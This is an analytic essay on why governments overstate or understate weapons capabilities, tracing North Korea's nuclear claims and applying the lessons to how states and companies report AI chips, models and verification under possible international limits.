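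On 3 September 2017, North Korea announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile. The US Geological Survey measured a magnitude of 6.3, which was 1.2 higher than for the January 2016 test. In one standard formula for explosions in hard rock, multiplying the yield by ten adds about 0.75 to the magnitude. By that formula, the 2017 explosion was about 40 times as powerful. Most published estimates of its yield exceed 100 kilotons.

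Seismic data can disprove a claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb more easily than confirm it. A magnitude of 5.1 is too small for a successful hydrogen bomb of the usual kind. But a magnitude of 6.3 doesn't prove that a bomb had a hydrogen stage, because the United States exploded a 500-kiloton bomb without one in 1952. North Korea's 2017 claim may have been wrong about the bomb's design, but the country had no need to exaggerate the force of the explosion.

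### Kim's offer in Hanoi and the sites outside it

By 2018 North Korea had tested six nuclear devices, so hiding that it had the bomb would have been pointless. But at summits with President Trump it again stood to gain from looking willing to disarm. In Singapore that June, Kim Jong Un promised to work towards the complete denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula. In Hanoi the following February, he offered to dismantle the plants at Yongbyon in return for sanctions relief.

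The value of this offer depended on what North Korea had elsewhere. Closing Yongbyon would nearly end production of bomb material if the site held 90 percent of the country's capacity, but most production would continue if it held 40 percent. Trump rejected the deal. He said afterwards that the Americans had raised other sites, one of them an undeclared enrichment plant, and that the North Koreans had seemed surprised the Americans knew about them.

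Kim had not given a formal declaration in Hanoi, so this was closer to the omission of 2008 than to what happened in 1992. Even so, more than a decade after the first test, he had an incentive to make the rest of his production look small. Once he had a bomb, he no longer had a reason to understate the arsenal, but he still had one to understate whatever he hoped to keep after a deal.

### Showing the factories, 2024 to 2026

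After the summits failed, North Korea began to publicise the kind of plant it had once denied having. State media showed an enrichment facility for the first time in September 2024. On 3 June 2026 Kim visited a new one at an undisclosed location. According to Prokerala's *North Korea's Kim inspects new nuclear facility, vows to 'exponentially' bolster arsenal* (2026), he said the country's capacity to produce weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years.

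The photographs were selective too. They showed rows of centrifuges, but the documents on the table in front of Kim had been blurred, North Korea Times reported. The photographs still revealed more than their captions did. The IAEA compared them with satellite images and identified the plant as a two-storey building at Yongbyon, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). It estimated that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. Hecker's hosts had told him in 2010 that the original plant had six cascades. The agency also found signs that an annex to another enrichment plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang, had started operating in January.

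These findings make Kim's claim plausible. But the agency has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, and room for 28 cascades does not show how many are working. In Seoul in April, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that increases in production were "not easy to calculate" without a visit, though he expected a significant rise in enrichment capacity (Euronews, 2026). A state that shows its buildings but admits no inspectors can let rivals assume that the buildings are full.

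Grossi told the agency's board on 18 November that workers had finished the exterior of another extension to the original Yongbyon plant by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Kim's sister, Kim Yo-jong, has called the country's nuclear status "absolute" and mocked the idea that it might disarm.

North Korea still wants concessions from other governments, but it no longer expects to win them by looking compliant. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that Trump was again eager to meet Kim in November, and that Kim has said he could return to talks if Washington dropped its "hostile policy" and respected North Korea's nuclear status. Experts cited in the report say he hopes recognition as a nuclear power would let him demand an end to UN sanctions. In 2008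 North Korea sought relief by declaring a limited programme and disabling part of it. It now apparently hopes to win relief by making disarmament look impossible, so a larger programme helps its case.

### How far the direction reversed

| Date and claim | Main audience | True or best-estimated value | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992: about 100 grams of plutonium, separated once | Inspectors | At least three operations; perhaps 6 to 13 kilograms | Understatement, of disputed size |
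| 2004: plutonium extracted from 8,000 rods | American visitors | Rods gone; sample consistent with plutonium | No clear error |
| 2004: no enrichment programme | American visitors | A large plant by 2010, after years of probable work | Understatement |
| 2006: a test of about 4 kilotons | China, in private | Less than 1 kiloton | Overstatement, probably an honest mistake |
| 2008: a declaration of nuclear activities | Governments in the talks | Plutonium within outside estimates; enrichment missing | Understatement by omission |
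| 2010: 2,000 working centrifuges | American visitors | Hall seen; operation unconfirmed | No clear error |
| January 2016: a successful hydrogen bomb | Rivals and the public | About as strong as the 2013 test | Overstatement |
| September 2017: a hydrogen bomb for a missile | Rivals and the public | Most estimates above 100 kilotons; design unconfirmed | No clear error in force |
| June 2026: production capacity more than doubled | Rivals and the public | New plants identified; output unknown | Unknown |

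North Korea's clearest understatements all came when it wanted something in return for restraint. It kept denying that it was enriching uranium for more than six years after it left the treaty. The denials largely stopped in 2009, when it gave up on the talks and no longer expected a reward for looking compliant. Germany's claims about its air force likewise changed direction in 1935, when it stopped expecting anyone to enforce the ban.

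The other half of the prediction fits North Korea less well. Once North Korea stopped hiding its plants, its claims about them were mostly credible, and visitors or satellites could check at least part of each one. The clearest exaggeration was about the design of a bomb inside a tunnel. A state outside an agreement may have more reason to boast, but it also has less reason to hide evidence that supports its true claims.

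The boasts were aimed at North Koreans as well as rivals. In 2010 North Korean engineers told Hecker that their new reactor would start operating in 2012, the centenary of the birth of the country's founder, Kim Il-sung, which Hecker called unreasonably optimistic. The date would have impressed North Koreans celebrating the anniversary, but a small power reactor that started on time would hardly have frightened the United States. Hecker also argued that the programme began for security but had also taken on domestic and international purposes. Announcing a hydrogen bomb in January 2016 could have helped Kim Jong Un at home even if no foreign government believed the claim.

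Bargaining is another possible motive, and the 2004 visit fits it well. Kim Gye Gwan warned the Americans that the arsenal could grow while they delayed, and offered them a freeze. A government trying to look strong to a rival and one seeking better terms in a deal make the same claims, so we can't infer the motive from the direction of error. The motive still matters, because a government that boasts to get better terms should moderate its claims after a deal, while one that boasts because it fears attack may not.

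Several boasts also came true. North Korea promised China 4 kilotons in 2006 and achieved roughly that in 2009. It claimed a hydrogen bomb in January 2016, and 20 months later tested a device powerful enough to be one. These claims overstated what North Korea had at the time, but they were useful evidence of what its scientists were trying to build. They were less useful for predicting when it would succeed. The reactor promised for 2012 came years late, although officials were right about the goal.

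North Korea left the agreement and got the bomb within four years of each other, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A tested weapon makes boasting safer because it makes an attack more dangerous for the attacker. But North Korea showed off its plutonium almost three years before its first test. It could probably take this risk because of its conventional forces, which Debs and Monteiro credit with deterring an American attack. A weaker state that left an agreement at the same stage might have had to keep its progress secret until the weapon was ready.

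## Where AI capability differs from nuclear capability

North Korea proved it had a nuclear bomb by exploding one. Foreign scientists could measure the explosion without learning how to build the device, and knowing its strength gave no one a defence against it. Most demonstrations of AI capability lack at least one of these advantages. How far the nuclear cases apply to AI depends on how easily a state can show, hide and measure an AI capability, and on whether rivals fear it enough to attack before it is ready.

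### Showing a capability without giving it away

The most convincing way to prove what an AI model can do is to publish it so that anyone can test it. But a rival that downloads the model also gains the capability, and may use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own defences. North Korea, by contrast, could prove that it had a bomb without giving one to its rivals.

Publishing a result reveals less than giving others access to the model. If a government announces that its model has solved a famous mathematical problem, mathematicians can check the solution without seeing the model. But they can't tell from the solution how much human experts helped or how often the model failed first. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 5 percent of its attempts. In 60 attempts, it has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a recording of a success would look much like a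 recording of a model that never fails. Viewers would correctly conclude that the model can break in, but they might greatly overestimate how reliably it does so.

Some military capabilities work only while the enemy is unaware of them. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) examines when a state should reveal such a capability. A secret weapon can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, but revealing it may help the rival counter it. Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal these weapons. Green and Long find that doing so can benefit a state in a long peacetime rivalry, depending on whether it could replace the capability and how well the rival could respond. They support this with a study of how the United States tracked Soviet submarines during the Cold War.

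Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give examples of the United States hiding one capability and revealing another. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a way to interfere with Soviet military command systems. It kept the method secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily and the method would have been hard to replace. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted their radio messages. It had other ways of listening, and changing the Soviet communications would have been slow and expensive.

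A simple calculation combines the two conditions. Let D be what a state gains in deterrence by revealing a capability, M the capability's value in a war, c the chance that the rival counters it, and r the chance that the state can then replace it. Revealing it pays if

D > Mc(1 − r)

Suppose a state's AI model has found a flaw in the software that runs a neighbour's ports. The flaw would be worth 40 in a war. Revealing it would add 10 in deterrence, but the neighbour would then have a 90 percent chance of repairing it. If the state could not replace the flaw, it would expect to lose 36 by revealing it, so it should keep quiet. If its model had an 80 percent chance of finding an equally useful flaw, the expected loss would be only 7.2, less than the gain in deterrence, so the state should reveal the first flaw.

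AI may therefore make governments more willing to reveal individual cyber capabilities, because a model that routinely finds software flaws makes each capability easier to replace. But the neighbour may have a capable model too. If the warning prompted the neighbour to search all its software for flaws, the state's chance of finding a replacement might fall to 50 percent. The expected loss would then be 18, and secrecy would again be better.

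This calculation leaves out the penalty a state could face under an agreement. If the agreement bans models that can carry out such attacks, a state that reveals the flaw also admits to having a banned model. Where the state would gain 10 and lose 7.2 by revealing the flaw, a penalty of 5 would be enough to make it keep the flaw secret. A capped state will therefore probably prove fewer cyber capabilities than it has. Its unproven claims could still overstate them, since a claim that names no flaw gives the neighbour nothing to repair.

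A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long write that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while misleading it about the technology. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach for weapons generally, since a state can show that a missile can hit a ship at a certain range without revealing the missile's technical details. An AI developer could let a neutral body choose a test network and watch the model attack it, without releasing the model. Rivals would still have to judge how closely the test resembled their own defences.

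Holmes also warns that appearances can mislead even specialists. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, while American ships stored better missiles out of sight inside the hull. A state may also boast to make a rival waste money rather than to prevent an attack. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal part of a capability to make competitors spend on defences against something they only partly understand.

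### Counting chips and judging what they do

Peaceful and military work can look the same to both nuclear and AI inspectors. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats this as a problem of distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The paper assesses distinguishability by the technology's physical features, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. It also considers integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is poor, and whatever they see is likely to reveal secrets about other things when integration is high.

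Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies along these lines and compared the attempts to limit them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from about 1970: agreements faced few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and, from about 1970, satellites: almost no agreements |

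"Dual Use Deception" uses the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and which are used so widely that inspections could expose other military secrets. The only agreement the paper found in this category was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it has few uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also recognized that inspections would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

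Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket or supplies for an army, and an inspector may not be able to tell which from its code. An inspector with enough access to find out could also learn about many other military systems and commercial products, which is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would be fundamentally flawed.

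This is a forecast rather than one of their findings. Their study left out technologies, such as electricity, that mainly improve other weapons, and in the collection they describe AI as that kind of technology. The forecast also depends on what an agreement limits. If the agreement caps a country's total number of advanced chips, an inspector doesn't need to know whether a particular chip serves a hospital or an air force, but the cap restricts hospitals too.

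A technology can also move from one part of the table to another. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that destroy satellites, partly because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was civilian but struggled to offer the Soviets a way to check.

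Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the missile limits of the 1970s possible, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962. The Americans still couldn't tell the two apart, because the Soviets used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. Once the Soviets put missiles in underground silos and built larger rockets for space, the Americans could distinguish them and stopped demanding inspections.

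Governments might make a similar change to AI on purpose. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that agree to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. They suggest separate hardware, isolated networks, or markers that only military systems carry. These differences would make claims about where a military uses AI easier to check, though the members would first have to agree to expose those uses.

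### What inspectors could observe

Other proposals start with the hardware. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) mentions checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. It argues that the most advanced AI work needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The American and Chinese governments have also discussed sharing methods for testing models.

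The table sets these ideas against the four things an official claim can be about, with two checks for inputs.

| Object of the claim | Proposed check | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Counting computing power and confirming where chips are | How much hardware the declared sites hold | What the hardware is doing |
| Inputs | Inspecting data centres with help from AI | Whether a site is training a new model or serving customers | How capable the new model will be |
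| Demonstrated capability | Shared methods for testing models | What a model did under known conditions | What it could do with better tools or more time |
| Deployment | Separate hardware, networks or markers for military AI | Which systems belong to the armed forces | How much authority officers give them |
| Intention | None of these | Nothing directly | What the government will decide in a crisis |

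An AI inspector could in principle examine the work at a site and report only whether it broke the rules, which would expose less than a visit by foreign experts. But such tools are not ready, and the political analyst Jason Ross Arnold warns in his AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that dangerous AI might arrive first. Where inspectors can't see something directly, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Others could then detect a violation from its effects, but only after the damage was done.

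Even a perfect count of chips may mislead people about capability. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Its developers credited better algorithms, among other things, for needing far less money and equipment than American companies had used. Suppose such improvements each year halve the computing power needed for a given capability. After three years, a state with 80,000 chips could do what would once have taken 640,000. Its declaration of 80,000 would be accurate, but a rival that still judged capability by the old ratio would underestimate the state's AI.

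A rival could draw the wrong conclusion from a country's chip stockpile. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Inspectors would therefore have a better basis for correcting claims about chips than claims about what those chips make possible.

Commercial publicity may make up for some of this. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe assume that companies will continue to lead AI development and that major advances will be fairly visible, because companies have strong economic reasons to publicise them. Nuclear weapons programmes had no equivalent. But commercial AI development could also be a cover for military work, so a rival can learn more from publicity about how good a country's AI is than about how its armed forces use it.

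### When developers underestimate their own models

North Korea's engineers apparently expected their first bomb to be at least four times as powerful as it was. AI developers can easily make the opposite mistake and underestimate a model, because it may have abilities that its testers fail to bring out. It may get a problem wrong when asked for an immediate answer but solve it when allowed to work step by step. It may also do much better with more time or with access to other software. Developers have no instrument that measures everything a model can do, whereas nuclear engineers can weigh their plutonium.

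Suppose a model solves 45 percent of a set of problems when it works step by step, and 70 percent when it can also use other software. Developers who have tried only the first method will honestly report 45 percent. If someone discovers the second method a year later, the same model will turn out to be much more capable than they said. A declaration about an AI model can therefore become too low without any change to the model, whereas a declaration about a nuclear stockpile can go out of date when the stockpile grows.

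Small tests cause a similar error. If a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts to break into a network, it has about a 35 percent chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. Its developers might then tell inspectors that it failed every time. Yet an attacker who could use the model to make 50 independent attempts would be more than 99 percent likely to succeed at least once.

A claim that a model can't do something is more likely to understate its ability than a report of what it has done. But a high test score can also overstate how well a model would perform in a real war, because a practice network may have no defenders watching it, or the model may have seen the answers during training. Secrecy can add to overconfidence, since, as Holmes points out, forces that never get to practise with a secret weapon may find that it performs badly in action.

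Honest officials may also stop testing at different points. A government that would be penalised for a high score has little reason to pay for more tests after getting a low score, while a government that wants to deter a neighbour has reason to keep testing until it gets an impressive result. The two could therefore publish different figures for the same model, even if both report their findings truthfully.

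*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models how an enemy's hidden attack can make a state less certain of its own chances of success. Stuxnet, the computer virus used against Iran's nuclear programme, inspired the paper. If a similar attack spoiled an AI developer's experiments, the developer might blame its AI model and sincerely report that the project was going badly.

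### Sabotage and the advantage of looking behind

In the nuclear cases, states near a weapon had reason to fear a preventive attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the same fear to restrain projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others by building it alone, rivals would sabotage the project, and that a state that expected this would hold back. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

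Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a country acts against a rival's weapon before it exists, whereas under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the idea to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter any project in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, because they think it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

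*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows mathematically why a lead in AI might be more frightening than a nuclear arsenal. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D]/π

where I is the cost of acting, π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, and D the damage from retaliation. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth about 12 when π is 0.9, but 910 when π is 0.1. Weapons that can survive an attack thus make waiting safe. The model assumes that no such protection exists in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A state that reached AGI and kept control of it would dominate its rival completely, so the rival could not count on retaliating later.

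James Fearon, a political scientist, rejects that assumption in Kreps and colleagues' collection. He thinks even AGI could not give a state high confidence of destroying a well-protected nuclear force, because the defender could use submarines, mobile launchers and decoys. If he is right, a nuclear power could lose the AI race and still deter an invasion, so it would have less reason to sabotage the winner. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders' beliefs matter more than the technical facts, so a government that wrongly expected to lose everything might still attack.

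Sabotage also requires knowing which projects are dangerous, and Arnold doubts that governments can find out reliably or fast enough. They would have to watch many laboratories and judge algorithms as well as buildings. Suppose one AI project in twenty is close to a decisive breakthrough, and a rival's spies flag 80 percent of the projects that are close and 10 percent of those that are not. Out of 1,000 projects, they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If the rival sabotaged any project with more than a one in five chance of being close, as in Spaniel's game, it would act on every alarm, and about 70 percent of its targets would not have been close.

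A government that fears sabotage gains by looking as if it is behind. Suppose a project is worth 50 to a state and sabotage would end it. If rivals would sabotage it 60 percent of the time when it looked close to success, but 20 percent of the time when it looked far behind, then looking behind would raise its expected value from 20 to 40. The government would advertise its progress only if a reputation for strength were worth more than 20. Arnold similarly thinks a campaign to understate its progress would be rational for China, although it would make the whole arrangement less stable.

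A state that really was behind would also say so, to avoid being targeted by mistake. Rivals would therefore learn as little from these modest claims as from the denials in Spaniel's game. A small state with little chance of building superintelligence would have less to fear from sabotage, so it might still exaggerate if it expected an ordinary invasion.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They want states to explain what would provoke them, begin with limited sabotage, and build up inspections, which nervous governments might accept more readily than an uncontrolled race. They think an AI project designing its own successors would probably take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving time to respond. If inspections worked, a false show of weakness would be harder to maintain. A state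 that refused inspections and fortified its data centres would give rivals further evidence of hostile intentions, so its secrecy could provoke an attack.

Stronger defences might change the incentives in either direction. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country's AI industry more resilient to deter conflict. A state that could absorb sabotage would have less need to hide its progress. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. Fewer governments might carry out that threat, but being mistaken for the leader would be much more dangerous.

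A leading state could also try to look harmless without looking weak. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage from AI and tries to convince a rival that it would not use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The rival sees the state's signal and decides whether to attack before the state gains the advantage. A promise alone would not be credible, since a state that intended to dominate its rival would make the same one. If the leading state could find a signal that only a restrained state would be willing to send, it could be honest about its capability.

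In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller advises a country leading the AGI race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival is already insecure. He admits that the American government has little influence over such claims, because companies that need investment have strong reasons to make AGI sound as powerful as possible.

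## Which way official AI claims are likely to err

No international limit on AI was in force in 2025 or 2026, so claims from those years can't show how a state would report to inspectors. But outsiders have checked some of those claims, and the results show how wrong officials and companies can be and who benefits from the errors.

### Two American estimates of Huawei's output

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a US under secretary of commerce, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make just 200,000 of its Ascend chips that year. He was responding to legislators who feared that China was gaining ground, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis put the year's shipments at 805,000. The research group Epoch AI estimated 800,000, but it compiles its Huawei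 figures from outside analysts, so its estimate adds little confirmation.

Kessler spoke of "production capacity", so he may have been counting only the chips China could make by itself. If so, his figure may have been about right. But SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of American export controls. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, uses two dies, so these were enough for more than 1.4 million chips. A legislator who wanted to know how many chips Chinese companies would receive would have heard a quarter of the true number.

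Six months later, the administration decided to let Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, sell its H200 chip to China. Officials had concluded that Huawei could produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 430,000 910Cs, and 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types. Even if "a few million" meant only two million, that would be more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for the 910C. Epoch AI's total for all Ascend chips could also be wrong, since half of it rests on Huawei's reported plan for a single type of chip.

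Each error suited the policy of the moment. The low figure in June supported the view that export controls were working, while the high one in December supported the view that Huawei could supply China anyway, so the United States would lose little by selling. Officials could have made both errors without lying, by picking the estimate that fitted their argument from several in circulation. Critics also had policy preferences. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2025) and wanted to keep the controls, wrote that it was far from clear China could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all".

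A mistake of this size matters for policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China AI computing power that its own factories could not match before 2028 or 2029.

### What Chinese companies and officials said

Huawei has played its position both up and down. In June 2025, Chinese state media quoted its chief executive as saying that the United States was exaggerating Huawei's achievements in AI chips. That November its founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted a surplus of computing power (Caixin Global, 2025). By September 2026 the company was admitting that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Around the same time Eric Xu, who heads the company, said that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

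The last two statements can both be true. American rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Huawei could lead there with modest output. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 production to provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. So even if Xu said nothing false, someone who heard only that Huawei outsells Nvidia could greatly overestimate Chinese hardware.

A more important omission from DeepSeek's statements concerns the chips it used. When the company released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue, examined the published models of several Chinese companies. Developers fill a model with starting values before training, and traces of these remain in the finished model. DePue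 searched for the hardware that would reproduce the traces. For DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the match was Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips that American rules bar from sale to Chinese firms. This identifies the hardware that created the starting values and makes it likely, though not certain, that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips.

DeepSeek's claim about Huawei may still be true, since a developer can train a model on one company's chips and run it on another's. But listeners who took it as a sign that China no longer needed Nvidia would have underestimated DeepSeek's use of banned chips and overestimated Huawei's progress. The omission helped DeepSeek avoid trouble over export controls and suited a Chinese government that wants domestic chips to succeed.

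Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had accused Moonshot in July of acquiring servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand. He also said the company had copied abilities from an American model by training on its outputs, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The accusation supported tighter enforcement and made Moonshot's success look less Chinese, so there was reason to suspect exaggeration. DePue's evidence supports the central claim about Blackwell chips, but it can't show where the chips were or whether the copying took place.

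Another Chinese company, Meituan, said it had trained a model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was possible. Meituan had disclosed that its chips had less memory than an older 80-gigabyte Nvidia chip, which ruled out Huawei's newer chips and pointed to one with 64 gigabytes. Cunningham estimated from the size of the model and its training data that the final run would have taken 50,000 such chips about 33 days. The claim is therefore plausible, although Meituan did not say how long the run took or how efficiently the chips worked.

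A national total can be harder to judge than a company's claim. A Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparison, performs about two petaflops on 8-bit numbers but only about one on more precise 16-bit numbers. The official total is therefore worth about 800,000 H100s if it counts 8-bit calculations, or 1.6 million if it counts 16-bit ones. ChinaTalk's median estimates for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million, so the official figure could be roughly right or less than half the true amount.

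Satellite images are another way to check official claims. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible on and around the buildings, then calculates how many Huawei chips that power could support. The result is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Local officials announced in September that one building was complete, which is consistent with August images showing little work left to do.

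A future building there can reportedly support 100,000 chips, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that only about 76 percent of that capacity will be in use, the reported rate for the district. On that assumption, counting the full capacity as installed chips would overstate their number by almost a third.

### Claims about what models can do

In the same week as Kessler's testimony, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said that Chinese models were only three to six months behind American ones, according to Swarajya. The administration thus described Chinese chips as scarce but Chinese models as nearly equal to American ones. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models anyone can download lagged the best models by six to ten months in cyber tests. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so Sacks may have understated the gap. But the comparison is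 rough, because the institute's finding covers only cyber ability and does not compare countries.

OpenAI rated the cyber risk from its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical". On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the model had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run. The institute considered this support for the rating, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The security company Irregular reported more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In a test on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top category.

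These results don't show that OpenAI erred in either direction. They also leave its motive unclear, because a high rating makes the model look powerful to customers but attracts attention from regulators.

### What this record can support

| Claim | Independent figure or test | Direction of error | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| US official, June 2025: Huawei can make 200,000 chips in 2025 | About 800,000 shipped | Understatement, unless he meant only Chinese-made chips | Defenders of export controls |
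| US officials, December 2025: "a few million" 910Cs possible in 2026 | About 430,000 | Overstatement | Supporters of chip sales to China |
| DeepSeek, April 2026: V4 optimised for Huawei chips | Traces of banned Nvidia chips | Understatement by omission | DeepSeek, Huawei and the Chinese government |
| White House official, July 2026: Moonshot used banned chips | Traces of the same chips | No clear error | Supporters of stricter enforcement |
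| Chinese government: 1,590,000 petaflops | Equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s | Unknown without the number format | Unclear |
| OpenAI: "Critical" cyber risk | Every completed run succeeded in one test; no top-level challenge solved in another | No clear error | OpenAI, in part |

These six claims were chosen because someone could check them, so they are a poor guide to how often official claims are false. Most concern companies, and none was a declaration to an inspectorate. But American export controls punish the use of certain chips, and they are the closest thing in this record to an enforced limit. The one clear omission by a Chinese company concerned those chips, as expected under the understatement view.

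The two large errors by American officials fit none of the three views, because they concerned somebody else's capability. When officials described Huawei, they had a policy to defend but no need to look strong or compliant, and the direction of their errors changed with the policy.

### Five kinds of claim under a limit

The incentives in the nuclear cases, together with these AI claims, suggest different errors for different kinds of claim.

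| Claim | Expected direction | Main reason | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential declaration of a capped quantity | Too low if the state is over the cap, otherwise about right | Inspectors punish an excess, and rivals do not hear the figure | Rivals get to read the declaration, and the state fears invasion more than penalties |
| Public speech about national strength | Too high, especially about quality and future progress | The state wants to deter an attack or impress its own citizens | Rivals threaten to sabotage a project close to success |
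| Starting level before cuts | Too high if each side must cut a percentage | A larger starting figure lets the state keep more | The agreement sets a fixed ceiling |
| Claim about a rival | Whichever way supports the speaker's policy | The rival's own correction is not believable | The speaker adopts a different policy |
| Statement of intention | Uninformative | States with opposite plans have reason to say the same thing | The state does something costly that only one kind of state would do |

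A violator can safely understate a quantity only by an amount inspectors would miss. If the operator at Horinger had chips equivalent to 120,000 H100s and declared 60,000, satellite images could not expose the lie, because both numbers fall within Cottier and Bye's range. Images can still rule out some claims. Part of the campus has buildings almost identical to the others but with far fewer cooling towers, so it probably holds no powerful AI chips. If inspectors could enter and count the chips, the margin of error would be much smaller.

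Declarations may also be too low because of what the agreement counts. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, of which about 1.03 million are in data centres abroad. A declaration covering only Chinese soil would leave out 37 percent of that computing power even if every official was honest. Inspectors should therefore check which locations a figure covers before judging whether it is false.

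In public speeches, it is safest to exaggerate things that outsiders cannot count, so a minister is more likely to inflate what a model will do next year than the number of data centres in the country. The December estimate of Huawei's output also suggests a motive unrelated to deterrence, which is to influence US export controls. Beijing gains by making Chinese chips look strong if that leads Washington to relax the controls, but it has reason to be modest if signs of progress lead Washington to tighten them.

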